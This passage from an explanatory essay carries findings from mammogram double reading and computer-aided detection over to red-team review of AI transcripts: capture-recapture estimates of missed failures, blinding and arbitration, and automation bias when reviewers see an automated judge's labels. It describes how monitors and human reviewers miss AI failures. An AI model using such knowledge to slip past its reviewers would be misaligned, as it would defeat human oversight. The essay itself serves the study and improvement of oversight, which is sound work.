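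In the other blood-cell experiment, averaging people's stated probabilities and correcting the average against known cases worked better than voting. Averaging keeps the information that several people were suspicious, even if none was suspicious enough to report the cell. The correction matters because reviewers can all be too cautious, and averaging alone would leave that shared bias in place.

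### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Two reviewers' results can also be used to estimate how many failures remain. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch are marked. If half are, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

Suppose A finds 40 failures in a batch of transcripts and B, working separately, finds 30, of which 20 are also on A's list. B has found 20 of A's 40 failures, which suggests that B finds half of all failures. If B's 30 are half the total, there are 60. The formula is

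estimated total = (number A found × number B found) ÷ number both found = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together the two reviewers have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures, so about 10 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The standard error of the estimated total is about 5.5, so even if the method's assumptions hold, the batch could plausibly contain anywhere from just over 50 failures to about 70.

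The estimate assumes that B is as good at finding the failures A missed as the ones A found. If the covariance is positive, B does better on the ones A found, because those tend to be easier. The overlap is then larger than it should be, which makes B look more thorough than they are and the estimated total too low. On average, the method recovers roughly

*s*ₐ*s*ᵦ ÷ (*s*ₐ*s*ᵦ + Cov(*a*, *b*))

of the true total, where *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ are the two reviewers' sensitivities. The covariance is the same as in the formula for joint misses, because two people who tend to miss the same failures also tend to find the same ones.

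In a batch with 100 real failures, the reviewers described earlier, who each find 95% of easy failures and 65% of hard ones, would each find 80, and about 66 of those would be found by both. The estimated total is 80 × 80 ÷ 66.25, or about 97, which is close to the true total. But the pair has found about 94, so the team would conclude that about three failures remain when there are about six.

The Norwegian averages produce a much larger error. Out of 1,000 cancers, each reader would flag 702 and the pair 816, so both would flag the same 588. The capture-recapture estimate would be 838 cancers in total, leaving only 22 that both readers missed, when the actual number is 184. The estimate leaves out any target that neither reviewer has any chance of finding.

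Reviewers chosen to be different can cause the opposite error. In the second railway program, where the covariance between a checker and a tester was negative, the estimated number of faults would be about 16% too high. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If five of A's 40 reports and five of B's 30 turn out to be harmless, and none of these is among the 20 they share, the estimated total falls from 60 to 44, and the number of failures still to be found falls from 10 to about 4. A team should therefore confirm each report before calculating the estimate.

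Reviewers with similar training will usually have positively correlated misses, so their estimate is best treated as a minimum. If it suggests that many failures remain, the team has good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate is weak grounds for stopping. To measure the correlation, the team needs known failures, such as seeded ones. Detecting a correlation as strong as the one in the easy-and-hard example would take roughly 400 known failures that both people had reviewed. The problem is far worse for aircraft controls and similar systems, where failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

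Nobody can count the attacks that would have worked on a model, but red teams could also use capture-recapture to estimate how many weaknesses it has. Two red teamers would attack the model separately and compare the weaknesses they find. The estimate may be too low, because both will probably start with well-known techniques and some weaknesses may not occur to either of them. They would also have to decide when two successful prompts exploit the same weakness. If they count two versions of one trick as different weaknesses, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises, which could hide the effect of their shared habits.

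## Double reading: blinded, unblinded and by consensus

When two people read the same transcripts, the team must decide whether the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and who settles disagreements. Screening programmes have tried most of the combinations. The choice affects how many cancers they find and how many healthy women they recall.

### Ways to combine two readings

The second reader can see the first reader's decision in unblinded double reading but not in blinded double reading. Some Dutch papers call unblinded reading "independent", which adds to the confusion over that word. When the two readers disagree, the simplest rule is to recall the woman. Alternatively, a third reader can decide alone, which Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues (2017) call arbitration in *Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus*, or a group can discuss the case, which they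 call consensus. They note that many studies use the two words interchangeably. According to Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, "arbitration" meant a group decision at 33 of the 46 centres in the English trial of reading order.

Practice varies within a single country. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers five British screening services. Four let readers see each other's decisions, and two sent every recall to arbitration, even when both readers agreed.

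An invented example shows which errors remain under each rule. Reviewers A and B from the previous section each find 80% of failures, and together they miss about 6%. Suppose they review 5,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain failures. Each wrongly reports 5% of the harmless transcripts, including 1% that both report. When they disagree, a third person upholds 70% of the correct reports and 20% of the false ones.

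| Rule | Failures found (of 100) | False alarms (of 4,900) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80 | 245 |
| Report if either wants to | 94 | 441 |
| Report only if both want to | 66 | 49 |
| Third person settles disagreements | 86 | 127 |
| The same, but B copies some of A's reports | 88 | 206 |
| The same, but B copies some of A's passes | 81 | 108 |

Reporting every case that either reviewer flags misses only the six failures that both reviewers missed, but it keeps every false alarm. The third person removes most of the false alarms but loses eight failures. Those six stay hidden under every rule because nobody raises them for discussion.

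The last two rows show what can happen when B sees A's answers. In the first, B agrees with half of the reports that B would otherwise have disputed. The third person never sees those cases, so the team finds two more failures but also raises 79 more false alarms. In the second, B doesn't report half of the cases that only B would have reported, and the team finds five fewer failures.

### What a second reader adds

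Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Thirteen radiologists read them in blinded pairs, and the programme recalled every woman either reader flagged. The second reader raised cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 examinations and false alarms from 23.4 to 28.7. If cancers that surfaced within two years are included, the first reader found about 71% of all cancers and the pair about 81%.

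The second reader's 82 extra cancers came with 530 extra false alarms, about 6.5 per cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader. The extra cancers tended to be less aggressive, and some might never have caused harm. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. A red team's second reviewer might also add mostly mild or doubtful failures, so the team should look at their severity as well as their number. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently if they had no colleague to catch their mistakes.

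*Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), an older Dutch study, found a smaller gain. Across 106,093 mammograms read by pairs of radiologists who discussed their disagreements, sensitivity was 63.9% with one reader and 68.6% with two. The second readers were not blinded, although they tried not to look at the first reader's decision before making their own. The eight radiologists' individual sensitivities ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%. Much of the gain depended on who read second, as two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected.

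In England, double reading with arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first readers alone would have. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) analysed a year of data on 805,206 women from the reading-order trial. First readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women, and at least one reader wanted to recall 6.19%, but arbitration reduced the recall rate to 4.08%. That was about 5,400 fewer women than the first readers wanted to recall. The second reader alone detected 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers found.

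Many of the cancers that one reader misses are not especially hard to see. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023), in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, studied a trial in Oslo that used layered breast X-rays. Pairs of readers detected 227 cancers, 71 of which only one reader had caught. Four radiologists re-examined the images years later and concluded that readers should have detected 69 of the 71. They knew the outcomes when they made the final classification, so hindsight may have influenced them. But in 20 cases, one of the original readers had scored the woman as normal while the other thought cancer probable or certain, which looks more like a lapse than a difference of opinion.

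### When the second reader can see the first decision

Cooper and colleagues used the English trial to test whether second readers follow the first reader's decision. The screening software could show that decision or replace it with the word "Entered". The second reader was blinded for 382,490 women and unblinded for 736,701.

Unblinded second readers followed the first reader's recalls but apparently not the passes. Among women attending their first screen, the second reader agreed with 74.7% of recalls when unblinded and 69.8% when blinded. In both conditions, the second reader recalled 2.3% of the women the first reader had passed. A recall may have more influence because it is much more informative than a pass, which only slightly lowers an already small chance of cancer. In the unblinded group, about 15% of the women the first reader recalled turned out to have cancer, compared with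 0.9% of all the women.

The effect is easy to overlook in the overall figures, because the readers agreed on 96.4% of women when blinded and 96.6% when not. Two readers who each recalled 5% of women at random would agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa calculated from the English figures is about 0.62 for blinded readers and 0.66 for unblinded ones. Two transcript reviewers who both pass nearly everything can likewise have very high raw agreement but a modest kappa.

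When a second reader copies a recall, the case can go without arbitration. In the unblinded group, this would have happened to about 3 women in 1,000. After arbitration, the recall rate was 4.16% with unblinded readers and 3.96% with blinded ones, a difference of 2 in 1,000. There was no clear difference in cancers found, and sensitivity over three years of follow-up was 82.6% and 82.4%. These results resemble the row of the invented table in which B copies A's reports.

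But blinding may not be the cause. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though they had no earlier decision to copy. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or different patients, or first readers may act differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision. Differences between centres are a less likely explanation, because the six centres that used both methods had results similar to the overall ones.

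A Dutch comparison deals with this problem better, because the same three screening units switched between blinded and unblinded reading every month. The programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. A third radiologist later judged the disputed cases, so the researchers could estimate the effect of arbitration. The table shows the results for 84,927 mammograms, as Hackney and colleagues report them.

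| | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Share of recalls with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded, recall if either wants to | 3.4% | 83.2% | 22.3% |
| Blinded, third reader decides | 2.2% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| Unblinded, recall if either wants to | 2.8% | 76.0% | 23.2% |
| Unblinded, third reader decides | 2.3% | 72.7% | 27.5% |

Blinding clearly helped when either reader could recall a woman. Blinded reading with a third reader had the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without one, and led to fewer recalls. But the third reader's decisions did not affect patients, so they may differ from decisions made in practice.

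Dutch second readers seem to have copied passes as well as recalls. The two readers disagreed about 57% of recalled women when blinded and 29% when not. With blinding, both readers flagged about 15 of every 1,000 women and only one flagged about 19. Without it, both flagged about 20 and only one flagged about 8, so about six fewer women per 1,000 were flagged at all. English second readers showed no sign of copying passes. This may be because a Dutch reader who disagreed with a colleague's pass sent the woman to hospital on their own authority, while an English reader only sent the case to arbitration.

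The first reader's seniority also matters. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 cases read by 11 people in north-east Scotland. The second reader could choose to look at the first decision, but nobody recorded whether they did. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did. Four of the ten readers tested agreed with the same partners at different rates depending on who read first, which is hard to explain by skill alone. Pairs that agreed more did not find significantly fewer cancers, but the study had no data on interval cancers, and the estimates for many pairs were imprecise. A junior contractor who reviews a red team leader's transcripts may feel the same pressure to agree.

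Some teams might let the second reviewer see the first answer and overrule it without involving a third person. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues tested this arrangement on 220 women in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), with software as the first reader in about half the readings. The first reader missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them. But the second reader dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers that the first had correctly flagged, which cancelled most of the gain.

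### What discussion discards

Norwegian radiologists discuss every woman whose mammogram either of them rates "probably benign" or more suspicious. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (2022), Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. The radiologists discussed about one woman in ten. They recalled 19,780, of whom 3,024 had cancer, and dismissed 30,242.

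Of the dismissed women, 117 had a cancer diagnosed before their next screen, which was 13% of all the interval cancers in the study. Another 277 had a cancer detected at the next screen. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high among dismissed women as among those both radiologists had scored as normal.

The group was not at fault for all of these cancers. If the dismissed women had developed interval cancers at the same rate as the women scored as normal, there would have been about 51. Discussion could therefore have caught roughly the other 66. Even that estimate may be too high, because a cancer can appear somewhere other than the spot that worried the radiologist. In an earlier Norwegian review of women who had been recalled, cleared and later diagnosed with an interval cancer, only 43% had been recalled because of the same finding.

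Recalling all the dismissed women would have raised the recall rate from 4.1% to 10.3%. That is about 77 extra recalls for each cancer that was later found, and some of those cancers would not yet have been visible. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening dismissed women again after one year instead of two. A red team can recheck a disputed attack more easily, by rerunning it the same day to see whether the model fails more clearly.

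The older Dutch study shows a much larger loss in one kind of review. Two radiographers, the staff who take the mammograms, also read every case, and they flagged 713 women whom the radiologists had cleared. Two radiologists then reviewed these cases and referred 122 women, 36 of whom had cancer. Among the women they did not refer, 28 abnormalities that the radiographers had marked later proved to be cancer, so the review rejected 28 of the 64 cancers that only the radiographers had spotted. When the radiologists discussed disagreements among themselves, they dropped only 25 women, two of whom had cancer.

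The radiologists may have given less weight to the opinions of lower-ranking colleagues. But these cases were probably also harder, since two radiologists had already passed them. Knowing about those earlier readings may have made the reviewers reluctant to reverse the decision.

### The case for discussion

A programme that recalls every woman flagged by either reader, without discussion or arbitration, has to examine many more healthy women. In the studies that Hackney and colleagues reviewed, arbitration cut recalls by 18% to 41%. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* describes a screening centre in Dublin where three to five radiologists met every two weeks to discuss disagreements. Readers disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings. The radiologists recalled 40% of the women they discussed and returned the rest to routine screening.

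The Dublin group seems to have dismissed few cancers. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* reports that the group diagnosed 108 cancers among the 2,565 women discussed. Of 1,285 women who later returned for screening, 12 had cancer at the site that caused the disagreement. The number missed may be higher, because the group had poor records of interval cancers. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) includes similar results from a British unit, which recalled 312 of 815 disputed cases after its meetings and found 40 cancers.

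Groups can also correct errors that both readers make. In two programmes that discussed every recall, the group overturned 10.7% and 17.9% of the recalls that both readers had wanted. False alarms are the only shared errors that can be corrected this way, because the group never discusses cases that both readers passed.

Some British centres prefer group meetings because staff can learn from each other's cases. This seems plausible, especially for a new red team still settling how to apply its rules, but Hackney and colleagues cite no measurements of this learning. They also found no evidence for the common belief that a group misses fewer cancers than a single third reader, because no study had compared the two directly. Less direct comparisons gave mixed results. In an experiment with test cases, consensus led to more referrals than arbitration, but an English study from the 1990s found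 a lower recall rate with consensus.

In a discussion, a dominant member can also sway the decision, and people may say what they think the others want to hear. One Finnish research team avoided discussion so that no reader could overrule another. A single third reader who sees both opinions without names attached would reduce this social pressure and take less staff time than a discussion.

### Devising attacks together or apart

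Red teamers have to devise attacks, and mammogram readers do nothing comparable, so evidence on that task has to come from elsewhere. Psychologists have compared groups that think up ideas together with the same number of people working alone. After the experimenters merge the separate lists and remove duplicates, the people working alone usually have more ideas in total.

*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) reports four experiments on why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. Group members might leave the work to others, worry about being judged, or lose ideas while they wait for someone else to finish talking. Waiting mattered most. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and lights showed them when somebody else was speaking. Those who had to wait produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked.

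Later research suggests combining the two methods. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) compared teams that worked together throughout with teams whose members first worked alone. The teams that started alone produced more and better ideas and were better at recognising their best ones. Ideas that built on a colleague's suggestion were no better than the others. However, *Productivity Is Not Enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) found that people working alone produced more ideas than groups but did not select better ones.

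A red team will therefore probably find a wider range of attacks if its members write their own lists before they meet. If one person types while the others watch and make suggestions, people are likely to lose ideas while they wait their turn. Choosing among ideas is less of a problem than in ordinary brainstorming, because a red team can try them on the model. Working apart also produces the separate lists needed for capture-recapture.

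Building on each other's ideas may be more useful in red teaming than in these experiments. When an attack partly works, the model's reply shows which part of the safeguard failed, and a colleague with different expertise may know how to exploit it. The experiments also involved short sessions on everyday problems, while a red-team exercise can last two weeks. The results support having red teamers work separately at first, but don't show for how long.

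### Separate judgements first

The screening evidence suggests that two transcript reviewers should record their answers before seeing each other's, then discuss the cases they disagree on. This should find more failures than one reviewer would, with fewer false alarms than reporting everything either reviewer flags. Blinding matters most when one reviewer is senior to the other or when the second reviewer has to challenge a pass alone.

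Some disagreements are not worth discussing. In the invented example, A and B disagree on about 420 transcripts, of which only 28 contain failures. If following up a false alarm takes a few minutes and a missed failure could be catastrophic, the team should report whatever either reviewer flags. Discussion makes more sense when each report leads to expensive work, such as retraining a model. To check whether discussion discards real failures, a team can add known failures to the transcripts and count how many a reviewer flags but the discussion dismisses.

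### When neither reviewer is wrong

The prediction is weaker when reviewers reasonably disagree about what counts as harm, such as whether a joke about a religious group is offensive enough to be a failure. In those cases, the rule for combining their answers determines whose standard applies.

Suppose one qualified reviewer in five would consider a certain reply harmful. If two reviewers chosen at random read it and either can report it, the team will report it 36% of the time. If both must agree, the figure is 4%, and if at least two of three reviewers must agree, it is about 10%. Whether the team reports the reply therefore depends on the rule and on who was working that day.

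In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) describe a red-teaming method designed with this problem in mind. Two people rated each conversation, and a third arbitrated when they disagreed. For attacks aimed at particular demographic groups, the researchers recruited raters from those groups, who proved more sensitive to the harm. The researchers treated disagreement as useful information rather than noise to average away.

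Greater sensitivity could mean that these raters recognised insults that outsiders missed, or that they had a lower threshold for calling something harmful. If an outsider didn't know that a phrase was a slur, a short explanation should change their rating. But if both raters understand the phrase and still disagree, more discussion may only wear down the less confident one.

Separate first judgements are still useful in such cases because they record the minority view before anyone can talk its holder out of it. The reviewers can then check whether they noticed the same passage and understood it the same way. If they did, the person responsible for the team's definition of harm should make the decision and write down the reason. The team should also recheck similar transcripts it has already passed.

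## How computer prompts change what a reader misses

Since the late 1990s, many mammogram readers have used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious places on the image. Newer versions use AI. The marks influence readers much as seeing a colleague's decision does. Red teamers face a similar influence when they read transcripts that an automated judge has already labelled.

### Marks and missing marks

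A mark, or prompt, helps when it points to a place the reader overlooked. Watanabe, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*, using 90 mammograms with visible cancers that other radiologists had missed and 32 healthy cases. Seven radiologists decided whether to recall each woman, then saw the AI's marks and could revise their decisions. They found 51% of the cancers before seeing the marks and 62% afterwards, with almost no extra false alarms. The two least experienced radiologists gained 26 and 14 percentage points, while three with specialist training in mammography gained between 4 and 7. The software's maker paid for the study.

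Prompts can also do harm. A mark on healthy tissue may cause a false alarm or draw attention away from a tumour elsewhere. If the tool fails to mark a tumour, the reader may assume there is nothing to find and search less carefully, or dismiss something they would otherwise have reported. A wrong mark is fairly easy to check because the reader only has to examine one spot, but checking for missed tumours means searching the whole image, which takes as long as working without the tool.

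### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias means relying on a tool so heavily that a person makes the same errors it does. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) traces the idea to aviation research and defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. A good tool's answer is evidence, so trusting it is not in itself a bias.

When the imaginary automated judge from the first section passes a transcript, the chance of a failure falls from 2% to about 0.6%, so a reviewer is right to want somewhat stronger evidence before reporting it. This reviewer will occasionally miss a failure because of the judge but should make fewer errors overall. The bias begins when the reviewer treats a pass as stronger evidence than it is, for example by ignoring a plainly harmful passage or not reading the transcript at all.

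People can also trust a tool too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. So if readers do worse on the cases a tool gets wrong, they don't necessarily trust it too much overall. Whether they do also depends on how often the tool is right and how clear the contrary evidence was.

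### The first generation of CAD

American regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. Early tests had been encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues gave 19 Italian radiologists 120 mammograms that the screening programme had passed as normal. In 31 cases, the woman had developed cancer within two years. The radiologists read the set unaided and then, one or two weeks later, with CAD. Sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, and false alarms from 17% to 24%.

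These figures depend on how the researchers scored the answers. If a radiologist flagged a cancer in the unaided reading, the researchers counted it as found with CAD even if the radiologist later dropped it. They chose this rule because CAD was meant only to add suspicions, but the radiologists did not use it that way. The software failed to mark 16 of the cancers, and across 304 readings of these, the radiologists reported a suspicion 77 times without CAD and only 31 times with it. If the researchers had scored those answers as given, sensitivity with CAD would have been at most 34%, and nearly all of the gain would have disappeared.

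The software missed about half the cancers in the set, so the lack of a mark on a suspicious spot could at most halve the odds that it was cancer. That reduction seems too small to justify dropping more than half of the suspicions. However, 15 of the 16 unmarked cancers showed only minimal signs, so many of the suspicions were probably borderline, and a small change in confidence could have reversed them.

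Two large American studies then found no benefit in everyday practice. Fenton, Taplin and Carney's *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007) compared results before and after clinics adopted CAD, and between clinics with and without it. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), the study covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD. With CAD, these seven recalled 32% more women and performed 20% more biopsies, but cancers detected rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Across all the facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer.

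The second study, published in 2015, examined newer digital mammograms, taken from 2003 to 2009 and read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. Watanabe and colleagues describe it as one of the most comprehensive studies. The radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists detected about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. None of these differences was significant. But among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who found 87% of cancers without CAD would find about 78% with it.

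Neither study assigned clinics or mammograms to CAD at random. The 107 radiologists typically used CAD for over 90% of their cases, so the few they read without it may have been unusual. A large English trial, *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), was more favourable to CAD. It found that one reader with CAD detected almost as many cancers as two readers without it.

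### Which readers CAD hindered

An average effect near zero could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that the marks helped in some cases and hurt in others. Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ayton of City University, London, investigated these possibilities in a series of studies.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) deliberately included cases that CAD got wrong. Twenty readers examined 60 mammograms with the software's output, and 19 others examined the same mammograms without it. Half of the cases were cancers, and the software had failed to mark half of these correctly. The readers with CAD had a lower average sensitivity, and the difference was largest for the cancers without a correct mark. The two groups consisted of different people, so some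 of the gap could reflect differences in skill.

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) examined which spots readers had reported in an earlier trial. Readers were more likely to notice tumours the computer had marked and less likely to notice those it had not. False marks made them more likely to classify harmless features as cancer. About 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with cancer were based on something other than the cancer. A study that counts only recalled women would score these decisions as successes, although the reader had not found the tumour. Red teams could make the same mistake if they count a transcript as correctly reported when the reviewer flagged a harmless sentence and missed the real failure.

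In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 50 readers who had examined 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). The original analysis had found no significant average effect. For the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers, most of which the software had marked. For the six best readers, it lowered sensitivity by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers. The size of this loss is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and covered few readers and few difficult cases.

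Computer prompts may harm skilled readers' performance more, because skilled readers can find cancers that the software misses, and the absence of a prompt may lead them to overlook one. Less skilled readers would have overlooked more of these cancers anyway. A red team that shows an automated judge's labels to its best reviewer might therefore cause the person most able to correct the judge to miss more of its mistakes.

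### Current AI tools

Today's AI tools are much more accurate than early CAD. Gommers tested one with 12 Dutch screening radiologists, who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists' average area under the curve rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it, and their reading time hardly changed. The AI alone scored 0.99, so on these cases they would have done even better if they had trusted it more.

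The tool rated how suspicious each case was and gave none of the cancers the lowest rating. The table shows how often the radiologists missed cancers at each higher rating.

| AI's rating | Cancers | Readings | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 59 | 708 | 74 | 31 |
| Medium-high | 12 | 144 | 65 | 55 |
| Intermediate | 4 | 48 | 26 | 29 |
| All cancers | 75 | 900 | 165 | 115 |

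The AI cut total misses by 30%, mainly among the cancers it rated most suspicious. The other 16 cancers accounted for 55% of the misses without AI and 73% with it. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled one woman with cancer when they read without AI, but only four did with AI, which had rated her case as intermediate.

Gommers also tracked the readers' eyes. With AI, they looked directly at 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the tumours instead of 4.4. They looked at less of the image after switching on the marks than before. This more selective search seems to have helped. By the study's classification, readings in which the radiologist never looked at the tumour, or glanced at it too briefly to recognise it, fell from about 71 to 34. Readings in which they looked for longer and still passed the case fell only from about 94 to 81. Prompts may therefore do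 more to draw a reader's eyes to a problem than to convince them that it is one. However, the shares of each kind of error did not differ significantly, and everyone had read the cases without AI first.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British readers with a median of 14 years' experience examined 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

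The false alarms did less harm, and median specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39% with AI. The tool displayed every suspicion that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a low score beside a mark may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case in which the three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers reported a false alarm there without AI, and two did with it. The marks still slowed the readers, whose median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

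The AI may not have caused all of the fall in sensitivity. Sensitivity and false alarms both fell in the second session, as they would if the readers had become stricter. Under the model used for d′, a change in threshold large enough to explain the drop in false alarms would also have lowered sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, leaving a loss of about 12 points to explain. This calculation is rough, because the AI's alarms might have caused even more false reports if the readers had not become stricter.

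Readers' eye movements only partly explain the missed cancers. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second instead of 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers attributed the undetected tumours to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in the fixation rate seems small beside a drop of almost half in detection. Some readers probably saw the tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

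### Wrong advice and experience

Other tools suggest a verdict on the whole case, which is closer to what an automated judge does. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes an experiment led by Thomas Dratsch at University Hospital Cologne, in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories. They were shown suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of cases that each group categorised correctly.

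| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. The gap in accuracy between cases with correct and wrong suggestions overstates the harm from wrong ones, because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. A comparison with unaided readings would separate the two effects.

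The experiment does not necessarily contradict Povyakalo and colleagues' finding that CAD hindered the best readers, because experience is not the same as skill at telling cancers from healthy cases, and the tools gave different kinds of help. An inexperienced reader who is unsure of the right category may accept the suggested one. A missing CAD mark does harm only if the reader could have found the tumour alone. A red team should therefore expect new reviewers to copy wrong labels more often than experts do, but experts' detection may suffer more when the judge overlooks a subtle failure.

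Researchers disagree about how to reduce automation bias. Dratsch suggested showing how confident the AI is. But the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes research in which telling people about an AI's accuracy led them to rely on it too much. Explanations look more promising in *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, a simulation with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. When the AI was deliberately made to give wrong answers, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases. Showing radiologists which areas of the mammogram the AI had based its decision on roughly halved that rate.

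An automated judge can explain its verdict in words, which might make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but cites no direct test of it. If a judge reports a failure, it can quote the passage for the reviewer to check. An explanation of why a transcript is harmless is harder to check, because the problem may be in a passage the judge never mentions.

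### When the reader sees the prompt

A tool can show its marks as soon as the reader opens a case or only after the reader has searched it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* points out that delaying the marks lets radiologists make their usual systematic search first, while showing them immediately may change how radiologists search from the start.

Gommers compared two versions of AI support with nine Dutch radiologists. They read 150 mammograms three times: without AI, with all its output shown at once, and with the marks hidden until they clicked a button. Each reader did the sessions in a random order, which avoids the main weakness of the British study. Gommers had chosen many cases that the AI scored wrongly. In 48 of the 150, it had given a cancer a low score or a healthy woman a raised one.

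On the 102 cases that the AI rated well, the readers' area under the curve rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.97 with it, whether the AI's marks were shown on request or at once. On the 48 cases it rated badly, the area fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with marks shown at once. A value below 0.5 means that the readers tended to find the healthy cases more suspicious than the cancers. This happened even without AI, so the cases that misled the software also tended to mislead people working alone.

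The difference between the two versions was not significant, but the study could not rule out an important difference. The reported averages imply that only nine of the 48 badly rated cases were cancers. Out of 81 readings of these nine, the radiologists recalled the woman 22 times without AI, 16 times with marks on request and 10 times with marks shown at once. A larger study might show that hiding the marks until the radiologist requests them leads to fewer missed cancers than showing them at once.

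In both versions, readers saw the AI's overall rating as soon as they opened a case. Even a radiologist who never clicked the button to show the marks knew whether the AI had rated the woman low-risk, so the experiment did not test what happens when people read first and see the AI's output afterwards. Seven of the nine readers preferred to see the marks only on request, and three of those seven would have hidden the overall rating too.

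Laboratory research suggests that reading the image before seeing the CAD marks helps. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports that over-reliance on the marks is particularly strong when they appear at the start rather than after a first decision. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a small study that reached a similar conclusion.

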